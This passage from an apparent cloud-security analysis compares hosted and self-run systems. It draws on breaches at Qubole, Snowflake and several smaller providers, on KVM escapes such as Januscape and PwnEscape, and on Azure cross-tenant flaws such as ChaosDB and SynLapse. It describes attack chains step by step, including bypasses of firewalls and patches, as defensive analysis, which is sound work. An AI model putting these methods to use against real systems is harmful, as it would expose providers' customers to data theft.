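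By Microsoft's figures, almost 400,000 Exchange servers were on the internet at the beginning of March, and about 82,000 still lacked the fix on 12 March. Roughly a fifth of the servers therefore remained open ten days after a public emergency, while several groups of attackers were at work. That is fast by the usual standards of corporate patching, but much too slow when attackers need only days.

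The July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents, followed a similar course. Researchers call these attacks ToolShell. Microsoft had released fixes for two flaws on 8 July, but attackers found a way around them, and on 19 July Microsoft warned customers that break-ins were under way. It said the flaws affected only SharePoint servers on customers' premises, not SharePoint Online. Eye Security, the Dutch firm that raised the alarm, found more than 400 compromised systems.

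ToolShell also shows that patching late can leave a server exposed even after the patch is installed. The intruders copied each server's machine keys, the secret values it uses to check that data is its own. Once the owner had installed the fix, the intruders could still get back in by using these keys to send data that the server accepted as genuine. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace the keys as well as install the update.

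These are the best comparisons available, and they favour hosting. But Microsoft is the only source for the claim that the hosted versions were safe, and it would like customers to move to them. Microsoft doesn't explain in its notices whether the hosted versions never had the flaws or whether it had already fixed them. The claim is probably still true, because mass break-ins at two services with so many users would have been hard to hide.

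A more serious limit is that both events are famous because self-run servers were broken into. A fair count would also include events that harmed hosted customers but not owners of their own servers, such as the 2023 theft of mail from Exchange Online with a forged token. The two cases also don't cover stolen passwords, the most common way into a hosted mailbox. They support only the narrower conclusion that hosting removes the danger of a known flaw that the customer hasn't patched yet. For small organisations without full-time IT staff, that danger is probably a large part of the total.

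### What insurers' claims add

Cyber insurers know which customers have made claims and can scan the internet to see what systems they run. At-Bay, an American insurer, reported that in 2023 businesses with self-managed virtual private networks (VPNs) from Cisco or Citrix were about 11 times as likely to suffer a direct ransomware attack as businesses with a cloud-managed VPN or none. A VPN gives employees a protected connection to the office network, and a self-managed one usually runs on a device at the edge of that network. Coalition, another insurer, found that customers with a particular Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim that year.

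Hosting does not explain all of this elevenfold difference. Companies that keep their own VPN boxes tend to be older and larger, with more old equipment behind the box and more money to extort. At-Bay's comparison group also includes businesses with no VPN, some of which have no internal network worth breaking into. If such differences accounted for a factor of three, which is a guess, the boxes would still roughly quadruple the risk. Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap.

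Both insurers also sell security services and try to steer customers away from equipment that leads to costly claims, so they have an interest in persuading customers that this equipment is risky. They also have a reason to be accurate, since an insurer that misjudges which equipment causes claims will set the wrong prices and lose money.

Email systems are harder to compare using insurance claims. Coalition reported that 56 per cent of its claims in 2023 were payment frauds or mailbox takeovers that began in an inbox. Many of these work by deceiving a person, for example with a false invoice, and a well-defended data centre does little to stop them. A difference in claims between two mail systems may therefore mostly reflect how well each filters fraudulent messages and whether it requires a second proof of identity at login.

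### How intruders get into customers' clouds

The table uses Google's own figures to show how intruders first got into customers' systems on Google Cloud despite the provider's defenses. Google Cloud's report for the first half of 2026 covers intrusions from the second half of 2025 and was published on 9 March 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*, 2026). The last column shows what the second half of 2025 would have looked like if only break-ins through software flaws had increased, using a calculation explained below.

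| Way in | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | If only software break-ins had increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in software that the customer runs | 2.9% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% | 26.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| Exposed interface | 11.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |

All four are on the customer's side of shared responsibility, and Google states that none of the software break-ins involved its core infrastructure. Google suggests that attackers changed their methods because its safer default settings had closed the easier ways in, but the percentages don't establish that. Suppose there were 100 intrusions in the first half, 3 of them through software flaws, and that in the second half software break-ins rose to 78 while the number of other intrusions stayed at 97. The share due to weak credentials would fall from 47.1 to 26.9 per cent,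 almost exactly the reported fall, even if the number of intrusions through weak credentials hadn't changed. Only the share of exposed interfaces fell further than this calculation predicts, and the share of misconfiguration fell by less.

Google also notes that the data covers only part of the activity it observed. It uses 2.9 per cent as the first-half figure both for all software flaws and for the smaller group that lets an outsider run commands, so figures for the two halves of the year may not be strictly comparable. In an informal post, *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (Security Boulevard, 2026), one of the people who released the report warned that the shift may have mundane causes and need not mean that AI is producing more new flaws.

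The same report also covers intrusions that Mandiant, which Google owns, investigated across the major clouds and hosted software in the second half of 2025. Intruders entered through an identity weakness, such as a stolen password or a deceived help desk, in 83 per cent of these cases, and through software flaws in only 2 per cent. These figures are very different from those in the report's other sample, probably because the two samples cover different crimes. Many intruders on Google Cloud scan for any unpatched server on which to run a cryptocurrency miner. Victims tend to call Mandiant about serious thefts, often from hosted software, where the customer has no server to patch and a login is the obvious way in.

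Credentials also stay dangerous long after they leak. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these keys still gave full control of their accounts. Of these, 526 were root keys, which carry every power the account's owner has. AWS has a policy for containing leaked keys, but an intruder can still do a lot under it. In another series of thefts from AWS accounts, attackers used credentials from customers' own compromised applications. AWS said that its services "operated as designed" (TechRadar, *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*), which seems accurate.

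Providers can still do a lot about their customers' mistakes. Amitai Cohen of Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, told Techzine (*Wiz sees big impact of AI on runtime security*) that 80 per cent of customers keep the default configuration. Making the default safer therefore protects most customers, though it may break programs that depend on the old behaviour. Cohen's example was an Amazon service that gives virtual machines information about themselves, including temporary credentials. A safer version had existed for years, but customers were moving to it slowly because it was not the default.

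### How two accounts at Qubole opened dozens of others

Some customers configure their own accounts carefully and still lose data because they have trusted another company. Qubole sells software that processes large sets of data inside its customers' own AWS accounts. To give Qubole access, a customer creates a role, a set of permissions that someone else can take on for a limited time, and attaches a trust policy that names Qubole's AWS account as the party allowed to use it. When Qubole has work to do, a user in its account asks AWS for the role and presents an external ID, a code specific to that customer. AWS checks the request against the policy and issues temporary credentials.

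In October 2026 an intruder obtained the credentials of two users in Qubole's AWS account. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), which investigates the intrusion, does not establish how. On 14 October someone behind a commercial VPN began to request customers' roles as one of these users. From the next day most of the requests came from a rented server. On 18 October the intruder also began to act as the second user, which carried Qubole's legitimate traffic, and took on roles at one customer after another.

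Every request included an external ID, and every one succeeded. AWS recommends the external ID, and the victims had followed the advice, as Sentra's *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer's Data Exposed* (2026) stresses. But the external ID is meant to stop one of Qubole's customers from tricking Qubole into working on another customer's data. It can't stop a thief who holds both Qubole's credentials and the external IDs, because the thief's requests then pass the same checks as Qubole's.

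Most of the roles were left over from past use. In a majority of the environments that Morrow and colleagues examined, the intruder's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account that month. According to Sentra, some companies had stopped using Qubole long before, but its roles could still read nearly all the data the intruder went after. A trust policy stays in force after the contract ends, until someone at the customer remembers to delete it.

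After obtaining a role, the intruder listed the customer's storage and downloaded whatever the role could read, in some cases an entire storage area in one session. The intruder also collected passwords and keys, about 100 in seven minutes according to Sentra, and tested whether they worked. Some were for the identity services Microsoft Entra ID and Okta, so the access a customer had given Qubole in one cloud could lead to accounts in others. The intruder changed and deleted nothing, which made the theft harder to notice.

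AWS's standard logs recorded each use of a role and each listing of storage, but not which files the intruder read. Customers who hadn't turned on the more detailed log that records this may never know exactly what they lost. Sentra counts "dozens" of Qubole customers as victims in one place and more than a dozen organisations in another. Morrow and colleagues give no total.

AWS said that its services had worked normally and that the intruder had used roles which customers had set up for Qubole, according to *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*, a Russian-language account by AndreyEx. No cross-tenant flaw was involved. The case is still a disappointing test of shared attack data. AWS received requests for many customers' roles from the same few unfamiliar addresses within days, but the published accounts credit Sentra, a data-security company that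 looked after several of the victims, with noticing the pattern.

Customers could have limited the damage by deleting unused roles, allowing Qubole's role to read only the data that Qubole needed, or accepting requests only from Qubole's usual network. The network restriction would have stopped this intruder, who never connected from that network.

### Snowflake

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies and runs on all three of the largest clouds. In spring 2024 a criminal group stole data from many of its customers. Mandiant, which investigated, helped to notify about 165 organisations that might be affected. The stolen data included call and text records for nearly all the mobile customers of AT&T, the American telephone company.

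Mandiant found no evidence that the thieves had broken into Snowflake's own systems. They logged in with customers' usernames and passwords, which malware had collected from employees' and contractors' computers, in some cases as early as 2020. The accounts had no second proof of identity, and many of the passwords had never been changed. Here too the platform worked as designed, but each user had to switch on the second proof. Snowflake later made it the default for new accounts.

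At Qubole, the theft of two accounts was enough to reach every customer that still trusted the company. At Snowflake, the thieves needed a separate password for each victim. They reached so many because many customers had kept the same weak login arrangement, much as the owners of identical mail servers share a flaw. A provider can therefore contribute to a mass compromise just by offering an unsafe option that most customers accept, even if it loses no keys and makes no mistakes in its code.

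Snowflake's customers put their data in its care, so they know roughly what a thief could take from there, whereas Qubole's customers gave it access to their own accounts. What a thief could take from those accounts depended on permissions that someone had written years earlier.

### Smaller firms that many customers trust

Firms such as Qubole and Snowflake are hubs trusted by many organisations, so an attacker who gains their access can reach many victims. The large clouds are hubs too, but they spend heavily on defence. A data-processing company with hundreds of customers may be similarly valuable to a thief but spend only as much on security as a medium-sized business. In the model by Brolley and colleagues, that combination makes a breach much more likely.

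Most organisations also trust a long list of hubs. To take invented figures, if a firm gives 20 suppliers access to its accounts, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing its credentials, the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Even with an excellent cloud provider, most of the firm's risk from outsiders' failures would still come from its suppliers. Google Cloud reports that 21 per cent of intrusions in Mandiant's cases from the second half of 2025 came through a trusted third party. In one series of intrusions, thieves used tokens from Drift, a sales tool, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts.

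Several smaller hubs suffered break-ins in the autumn of 2026:

- Chainstack runs servers for cryptocurrency businesses. An intruder entered through a test system that still had its default administrator password, and three days later reached the systems that serve customers. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) adds that the firm noticed and cut off access after five days.
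- Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches within weeks. In the earlier one, intruders used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. In the later one, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), they broke into an outside cloud company that hosts its servers.
- Someone entered Rackspace Spot, a discount cloud, with stolen logins on 17 November. Rackspace heard of it a day later from a customer. It then decided to close the service, as TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) reports, and gave customers until 8 December to leave.
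- Acquia, which hosts websites, said that intruders might have copied settings from customers' systems, including passwords. Acquia's *Customer and Partner actions* (2026) tells every customer and partner to delete and replace the credentials stored there.

Large providers' automatic checks are good at catching mistakes like a default administrator password on a system open to the internet. But these four cases are not a random sample, and breaches at small companies without customers to warn rarely make the news. Lack of money can't be the whole explanation either, since investors valued Fireworks AI at $17.5 billion in July 2026. Fast-growing companies can win customers' trust much faster than they build a security team.

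A strong provider doesn't remove the danger if the customer grants it too much access. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes a company that set up its AWS account to accept requests from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, so that new versions of its software could be installed automatically. In August 2025 thieves altered a popular programming tool, and the altered version stole a GitHub token from one of the company's developers. They used the token to find the credentials of an automated account, then used GitHub's connection to take on a role at AWS. The role could create other roles, so they created one with full administrator rights. Less than 72 hours after stealing the token they controlled the AWS account, and they then copied files and destroyed production servers.

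Organisations that avoid the cloud also depend on shared suppliers through which an attacker can reach many victims. In 2020 Russian spies hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, mostly on their own servers. In 2021 criminals spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses through Kaseya, a tool that IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. Moving back on-premises would not have protected those victims. Large clouds reduce the effort needed to attack each further victim, because every customer's account responds to the same kind of request. Sentra found that the intruder in the Qubole thefts needed about a second to take on each role.

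## Virtual machine escapes: the boundary between customers on one server

An attacker who escapes from a virtual machine doesn't need other customers' credentials, unlike the thieves who robbed Qubole's and Snowflake's customers. The attack starts inside a machine that the attacker may have rented legally. In 2026 researchers published four such escapes from systems that use KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Many clouds depend on KVM, including OVHcloud, a large French provider that runs nearly all its virtual machines on it.

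### How a hypervisor keeps customers apart

The operating system inside a virtual machine, known as the guest, uses memory addresses as if it had a computer to itself. The hypervisor keeps a table for each guest that translates these addresses into locations in the physical memory of the server, known as the host. The processor uses this table whenever a program in the guest reads or writes memory. If no entry in one customer's table leads to another customer's memory, no program in the first customer's machine can directly read the second customer's data.

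But a guest also needs the host to imitate disks and network cards, share out processor time, deliver interrupts (signals that a packet has arrived, for example) and pass packets on to the real network. In a KVM system, the Linux kernel, the core of the host's operating system, does most of this, and a companion program such as QEMU or Firecracker imitates the devices. *CVE-2026-99999*, by the hosting firm ITLDC, warns administrators that changing or hiding the control panel they use to manage their machines makes no difference, because the kernel beneath it still handles the guests' packets.

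All this host code reads data supplied by an untrusted guest, and it runs with far more privileges than the guest has. The translation tables don't confine host code, so one mistake in it can let a guest get around them. Security researchers call the host code that a guest can reach the host's attack surface. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products for running untrusted code on six measures, including attack surface, history of published flaws and speed of patching.

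Cloud providers put many customers on one server to keep prices low. A single host for OVHcloud's virtual private servers, a basic type of rented machine, runs several hundred customers' machines (Levrard, 2026, *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*). Each customer normally has full administrator rights inside their own machine and may run any program there. Vercel, which hosts websites and rents out "sandboxes" where AI agents can run code, assumes that this code is hostile, controls the whole virtual machine around it and is trying to reach the host or another customer (Vercel, 2026).

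### Januscape

On 6 July 2026 the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim published a flaw in KVM, CVE-2026-53359, that had gone unnoticed for about 16 years. Kim (2026) describes it in *Januscape* as a way for a guest to attack its host on both Intel and AMD processors. According to The Hacker News (2026), Kim believes it is the first publicly known escape to work on both.

The fault is in code that few systems still need. Before processors could translate a guest's addresses themselves, KVM had to maintain extra "shadow" tables for each guest. Most servers now leave this translation to the hardware. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that the old code is used again in nested virtualisation, which means running one virtual machine inside another. A customer might do this to test software that creates virtual machines. Krell thinks the fault lasted so long because nested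 virtualisation is optional and few people had reviewed the code behind it.

To save work, KVM reuses pages of its shadow tables. Before reusing a page, it checked that the page covered the right part of memory, but not that it had the right role. KVM could therefore lose track of which pages were still in use and go on using memory it had already released. The repair adds the missing comparison in a single line, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*.

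The public demonstration only crashes the host. Kim says that a second exploit, which he has not released, takes full control. The size of his reward from Google makes this believable. Kim had entered the flaw in kvmCTF, a contest that Google (2024) set up to find weaknesses in KVM. Contestants reserve time on a test server, where they control the only virtual machine and try to attack the host. Google pays only for zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet, and its largest reward is for a full escape. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Kim received $250,000, which would be a lot for an exploit that only crashed the host.

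The contest doesn't show that Kim could have broken into Google Cloud, because the test server had no other customers and was not part of the live service. Kim named Google Cloud and AWS among the clouds that should worry about Januscape, but only hosts that run strangers' virtual machines and let them use nested virtualisation are at risk.

Kim published two related escapes in the same year. ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) affects KVM on Arm processors, where no one had publicly shown an escape before. Two operations in the code that imitates interrupt hardware could overlap in the wrong order, which let a guest run commands on the host. Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) is another fault in the shadow-table code, in the part that clears out old pages. Three escapes from one person suggest that KVM contained more faults than the small number of publicly known escapes had implied. They may also reflect how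 quickly someone who knows one part of a program well can find more faults nearby.

### How OVHcloud repaired a million virtual machines

OVHcloud heard about Januscape on 7 July, a day after the demonstration became public. It ran about a million virtual machines on tens of thousands of hosts. In an internal test, the demonstration crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes. OVHcloud worried that customers might try it on their own virtual machines and bring down hundreds of others, and that somebody would soon publish a way to take control of a host.

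Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* recommends turning off nested virtualisation, which blocks the attack. OVHcloud decided against this because it couldn't tell which customers used the feature and needed the feature itself to move running machines between hosts. Repairing the kernels while they ran would have required weakening one of their protections, and moving every machine to a repaired host would have taken months. So OVHcloud built its own repaired kernel that evening and restarted all its hosts without asking customers first. It installed the new kernel everywhere before the restarts, so that a host would come back repaired even if an attacker crashed it.

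The work finished on the eleventh day, but some customers' machines did not start again, and forced restarts corrupted data on several others. On the first night, 20 to 30 of about 6,000 hosts needed help to restart. OVHcloud kept its public announcements to a minimum at first because it thought publicity would tempt more customers to try the attack, and some customers learned of the restarts only when their machines went down.

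OVHcloud's eleven days is slow compared with the four AWS took to repair Athena, but AWS had received a private report and didn't need to restart its customers' machines. OVHcloud still did better than the owners of Exchange servers in 2021, many of whom had not installed the emergency fixes after ten days. Being larger did not make OVHcloud faster. *Preventive emergency maintenance on our cloud platform* describes how Cyso Cloud, a smaller Dutch provider, carried out its maintenance on 7 July, when OVHcloud was still testing its patch. The advantage for customers is that they have nothing to do, and any competent host can offer that.

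### PwnEscape

In August 2026 Vercel offered researchers up to $1 million in total, and up to $50,000 per report, to break out of its sandboxes. Vercel runs each sandbox in a microVM, a very small virtual machine, using Amazon's open-source program Firecracker. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai won the $50,000 maximum with a flaw that he later named PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999).

The flaw, which dated from 2008, was in the part of the host's Linux kernel that processes network packets, not in Firecracker or KVM. A packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. To save time, a guest can leave the host to calculate this number and specify where in the packet to write it. The kernel checked the packet's header, then wrote the checksum without making sure that the specified position lay outside the header. A hostile guest could thus alter a header that had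 already been checked, and the kernel would still rely on the earlier result, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. The fix makes the kernel discard such packets. Michael Tsirkin, who wrote it, calls it an additional safeguard and plans a fuller check of what guests supply, according to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*.

Early reports made the attack on Vercel sound worse than it was. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* described a complete escape to the host with access to other customers' machines. Later accounts separate two demonstrations:

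| | Vercel's live service | pwn.ai's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers showed | Repeated leaks of host memory, about 32 bytes per packet | Code running on the host with full administrator rights |
| Firecracker's jailer | Not the obstacle tested | Switched off |
| Who confirmed it | Vercel | pwn.ai's own report |

The leak was serious by itself, since a host's memory can contain other customers' data or keys. But nobody has publicly shown control of one of Vercel's live hosts. In the laboratory, the researchers ran Firecracker with full administrator rights and without its jailer, a companion program that removes most of Firecracker's privileges. An attacker who takes control of Firecracker when it is jailed can do much less. According to iTnews, operators are not supposed to run Firecracker without the jailer.

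The laboratory result therefore proves that the flaw can lead to control of a host, but it doesn't show how hard this would be on a properly configured one. The jailer may not fully protect the host, because it restricts Firecracker, not the kernel, and Yibelo also reported limited changes to the host kernel's memory. According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, the laboratory tests also crashed a server and the virtual machines on it. No one has confirmed a malicious use of the flaw.

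Yibelo's team found the flaw in three days with a system built around OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and paid under $700 to use the model. That figure excludes the time of the people who chose where to look and checked the results. The reward was about 70 times the model bill. Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at Perplexity AI, reported finding the same flaw in less than two hours after seeing a screenshot of the reward, with one word as a hint. Yibelo replied that finding it had become much easier once developers were discussing it on public mailing lists. The developers took several weeks to agree on a repair, so attackers who learn that a flaw exists may now have time to find it before most hosts can install the fix.

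Some researchers thought $50,000 was far too little, and one engineer guessed that criminals would pay $1 million. Vercel was paying to protect its own service, but the flaw affected Linux hosts everywhere, so the company received only a small part of the benefit, as financial firms do when they pay for backup cloud providers. Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, suggested a common fund for flaws that affect the whole industry.

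### Why AWS had no emergency

On 15 October AWS published a bulletin listing Linux versions from 4.4 to 6.18 as affected by PwnEscape. AWS said the flaw did not affect EC2, which rents out virtual machines, or Lambda and Fargate, which run customers' programs without making them manage a server. Among smaller hosts, Netcup began restarting its servers to install the fix, while Hetzner put a temporary filter in place. Ubuntu and SUSE, which package Linux for many other companies, were still preparing some of their fixes at the end of October.

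For EC2, the likely reason is the Nitro system. AWS vice-president Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that Nitro handles networking and storage on dedicated hardware. An ordinary Linux host processes its guests' packets itself, but on a Nitro server those packets should never reach the faulty code.

This reason may not apply to Lambda and Fargate, because Amazon developed Firecracker to run such services. AWS may have listed them as "not affected" in its 15 October bulletin because it connects their microVMs to the network in a way that avoids the flaw, or because it had already repaired them. The Linux developers had accepted the fix on 8 October.

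Vercel's sandboxes also ran on AWS's machines. Vercel rents entire servers from EC2, without AWS's hypervisor, and runs its own host system and Firecracker. Under the shared responsibility model, the faulty kernel was therefore Vercel's responsibility, and AWS could truthfully say that EC2 was unaffected while one of its customers was leaking memory. A company that rents a sandbox from Vercel depends on the skill of both firms.

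Organisations with their own KVM servers had to install the same patch. Outsiders usually have no virtual machines on those servers, so an attacker would first have to break into one, perhaps through an unpatched website. Even if that machine was a minor one, an escape from it could give the attacker control of everything on the same host. An on-premises server has fewer potential attackers, but its owner may take longer to patch it than OVHcloud or Netcup would.

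PwnEscape also weakens the case for spreading customers over several providers, which helped in the 10,000-organisation example only because each provider's risk was independent. Ten providers that all run Linux hosts with the same network code share any flaw in that code, as Windows users did in 2003. AWS avoided the rush to respond partly because it had built a different system.

AWS's own software has flaws too. On 7 April 2026 Amazon registered a fault in Firecracker. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes it as a write outside the permitted memory in the code that imitates devices. Someone with administrator rights in a guest could crash Firecracker and perhaps run code on the host, although running code required further conditions, such as an unusual guest kernel.

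### What AWS has proved about its hypervisor

AWS added a further barrier, the Nitro Isolation Engine, in June 2026, when servers with its Graviton5 processor became generally available. This small program sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and has sole control of the translation tables. The rest of the hypervisor can't access a customer's memory directly and has to make requests through a short list of calls. If the small program is correct, a mistake elsewhere in the hypervisor should no longer expose customers' data.

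AWS tried to establish this by formal verification. Engineers describe a program and its intended behaviour in mathematical terms, then prove that the program always behaves that way, with software to check every step of the proof. Testing tries many cases, whereas a proof covers every case that the mathematical description includes. Saidi lists four results:

- No unauthorised party can read or change a guest's private data.
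- Every verified call does what its specification requires.
- The program never stops with an error while it is running.
- The program never reads or writes memory that it should not, which rules out faults of Januscape's type in the code that the proof covers.

*Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement by AWS's team to researchers, gives the proof's size as about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, and a presentation by AWS (2026) gives 330,000. So far the proof covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS says that it will extend the work to the engine's other main parts. The proof assumes that the hardware is correct and that the compiler, which turns the written program into machine instructions, makes no mistakes. The assumption about hardware matters because processor leaks such as L1TF Reloaded and VMScape, which let one program infer another's data from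 the chip's behaviour, are a second route across the boundary.

AWS overstates the result when it calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", because the proof covers only one component, and only on Graviton5. It doesn't cover machines with Intel or AMD processors, which are the ones Januscape affected. It also doesn't cover the dedicated hardware that now processes guests' packets. Moving that work off the host protected EC2 from a flaw in Linux, but software on the Nitro hardware still has to process untrusted packets.

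Outsiders can't easily tell how good that program is. Anyone can read Linux's code, yet two serious faults survived in it for 16 and 18 years. AWS has promised more openness about the Isolation Engine. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that customers would be able to examine the code and the proofs, but at the general release Saidi still described independent inspection as a plan. If outside experts check the proofs, the case for AWS's isolation will depend much less on trusting AWS.

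### What one escape gives an attacker

An escape gives the attacker one server. At worst that means several hundred of OVHcloud's million virtual machines, or a few hundredths of one per cent, which is about a thousandth of the 45 per cent at which the single cloud lost its advantage in the 10,000-organisation example. The customers on that server may lose more than it holds, though, because their machines' memory often contains passwords and temporary credentials. An intruder could use these to enter those customers' storage or their accounts elsewhere, as the Qubole thief tried to do.

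An attacker could reach a whole cloud by repeating the escape on one host after another. Suppose a provider has 30,000 hosts and places new virtual machines on them at random. The attacker would need about 21,000 virtual machines to land on half of the hosts. Providers limit how many machines a new account can start, and failed attempts to exploit this kind of flaw tend to crash some servers, so the provider would probably notice long before the attacker had reached every host. The danger is greatest in the first days after a flaw becomes public, when all the hosts are still vulnerable and the provider can't restart them all at once.

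A quicker way would be through the control plane. Every host receives instructions from it and needs a credential to do so. An intruder who captures one server gains little more than that server if the control plane accepts only a host's requests about its own machines, but could reach thousands of servers if it accepts requests from any host about any customer. The provider's internal rules therefore matter more than the escape itself, and customers can rarely inspect them. None of the four escapes of 2026 came with a public demonstration of using the control plane this way.

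### Can an attacker choose the neighbours?

An attacker who wants a particular company's data must first get a virtual machine onto the same server. In 2009 researchers from the University of California, San Diego, and MIT showed that this was possible on Amazon's EC2. They worked out roughly where a target was running, then started many virtual machines and often got one onto the same server. Providers have rebuilt their networks since then, so the 2009 success rate is a poor guide to today's clouds.

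If a cloud places virtual machines at random across 30,000 hosts, an attacker who starts 100 of them has a 0.3 per cent chance of getting one on the same host as a target that occupies a single host. If the attacker knows the target's region and machine type, and only 500 hosts match, the chance rises to 18 per cent.

Customers with more machines are easier to find. If a company spreads 50 machines over 50 of the 30,000 hosts, as reliability engineers recommend, the same attacker has a 15 per cent chance of sharing a host with at least one of them. The attacker would then reach one of the 50 machines, but that machine may contain passwords for the others. Customers who can't accept this risk can pay for a server reserved for them.

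Criminals who will take anybody's data don't need to target a particular customer. They can reach the most customers from cheap, crowded hosts, but OVHcloud says that many customers use its virtual private servers for testing. Databases and other sensitive systems tend to run on its more expensive machines, with fewer to a host.

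## Cross-tenant flaws in shared cloud services

Many cloud customers rent only finished services, not virtual machines. Examples are a database, a tool that builds software, a scheduler for maintenance scripts, and a notebook (a web page where analysts write and run code). The provider's engineers write the software that controls whose data each request may reach. That software is a second boundary between tenants, in addition to the hypervisor.

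Outsiders have examined the boundary between customers in a shared cloud service much less than they have examined the hypervisor. Anyone can read KVM's code, and many rival firms depend on it, whereas a large provider runs dozens of services on code that it mostly keeps private. A service also acts on its customers' behalf, so its machines hold credentials that give access to customers' data, or can fetch them from a central management server. An attacker who escapes a virtual machine gains access to one server, but an attacker who steals a service's credentials can reach every customer whose data those credentials unlock.

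### ChaosDB

Cosmos DB is Microsoft's leading cloud database. Each account has a primary key, a long-lived password that lets its holder read, change and delete everything in the account. In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter notebooks so customers could analyse and chart their data without leaving the service. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, Microsoft turned the feature on for every new account from February 2021, and it switched off automatically if the customer didn't use it within three days.

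In August 2021 Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik, researchers at Wiz, opened a notebook on their own account and tried to find out what lay beneath it. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes how they got from there to other customers' databases:

1. The notebook ran in a container, a walled-off space on a larger machine, and most code in it ran with few rights. Code in the C# language ran with full administrator rights, apparently by mistake. A few lines of C# made the researchers administrators of their container.
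2. Firewall rules kept the container away from certain internal addresses, but Microsoft had placed the rules inside the container. The researchers deleted them with one command.
3. One of the forbidden addresses belonged to WireServer, which supplies Azure machines with their settings. It treated the researchers' requests as coming from the host machine, which Microsoft owned, and returned a package of certificates, the files with which machines prove their identity. The researchers expected one certificate with its private key and got 25.
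4. One certificate let them log in to the software that managed the whole cluster of machines. There they listed more than 500 customers' accounts, with the primary keys in encrypted form. Another of the 25 certificates decrypted the keys.

The researchers then scanned Microsoft's network and found more than 100 of these management systems open to the internet. The certificate they had used was named for a cluster in the western United States but also worked in other regions. An attacker could therefore have kept this access without opening the notebook again.

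Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August. Within two days Microsoft had switched off notebooks for all customers, and by 16 August it had cancelled some of the credentials. It paid Wiz $40,000 and confirmed that several thousand customers were affected. On 26 August it wrote to more than 30 per cent of Cosmos DB's customers, asking them to replace their primary keys. Microsoft could fix the flaw itself, but it left customers to replace the keys, presumably because a sudden change would have stopped their programs from working.

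Microsoft and Wiz disagreed about who was at risk. Microsoft explained in *Update on Vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) that it had notified customers who used notebooks or opened an account between 7 and 13 August, when the researchers were active. Wiz replied that the flaw had existed for months and had probably exposed most Cosmos DB customers.

Microsoft also searched its logs for earlier attacks and found no unauthorised access except the researchers'. On the question-and-answer page for *ChaosDB*, Wiz answered "We don't know" to whether anyone else had used the flaw. Microsoft's search is evidence that no one had, but requests made with a stolen primary key look much like those from the customer's own program. Microsoft advised customers to check their diagnostic logs for unfamiliar addresses, which only helped those who had switched the logs on. If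 customers had blocked connections from the internet, an outsider could steal their key but not use it.

### AutoWarp, SynLapse and Azurescape

Researchers found three similar flaws in other Azure services at about the same time. Azure Automation runs scripts for several customers on the same virtual machine. Each script can get a token for its owner's account from a small server inside that machine, at a numbered address called a port. *AutoWarp* (Tsarimi, 2022) describes requesting tokens from neighbouring ports and receiving other customers' tokens, because the servers never checked who was asking.

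Within a day the list of exposed companies included a telecommunications group, two car makers and a banking conglomerate. With each token, a thief could have done whatever the customer allowed its own scripts to do. Microsoft fixed the flaw in four days by requiring each request to include a secret that only the right script has.

SynLapse took much longer. Azure Synapse gathers data from a customer's other databases, so it stores the passwords to them. Tzah Pahima of Orca Security, the cloud-security company where Tsarimi also worked, found that a faulty component for connecting to Amazon's Redshift database let a customer run commands on a machine that many customers shared. The machine's memory contained other companies' passwords and a certificate for an internal management server. Through that server, an attacker could take over another customer's workspace knowing only its name.

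Pahima (2022) argues in *SynLapse* that the certificate was the main fault, because somebody will eventually manage to run code on any shared machine. Microsoft first tried to stop attackers from running code. Its first patch, in late March 2022, refused requests that named the faulty type of connection, but Pahima got around it by labelling the same attack as a connection to Microsoft Access. The second patch failed to block another label. The third patch worked and came 101 days after the original report. Microsoft had cancelled the certificate five days earlier, and at the end of May it moved the work to short-lived machines whose tokens grant limited access, much as Orca had recommended.

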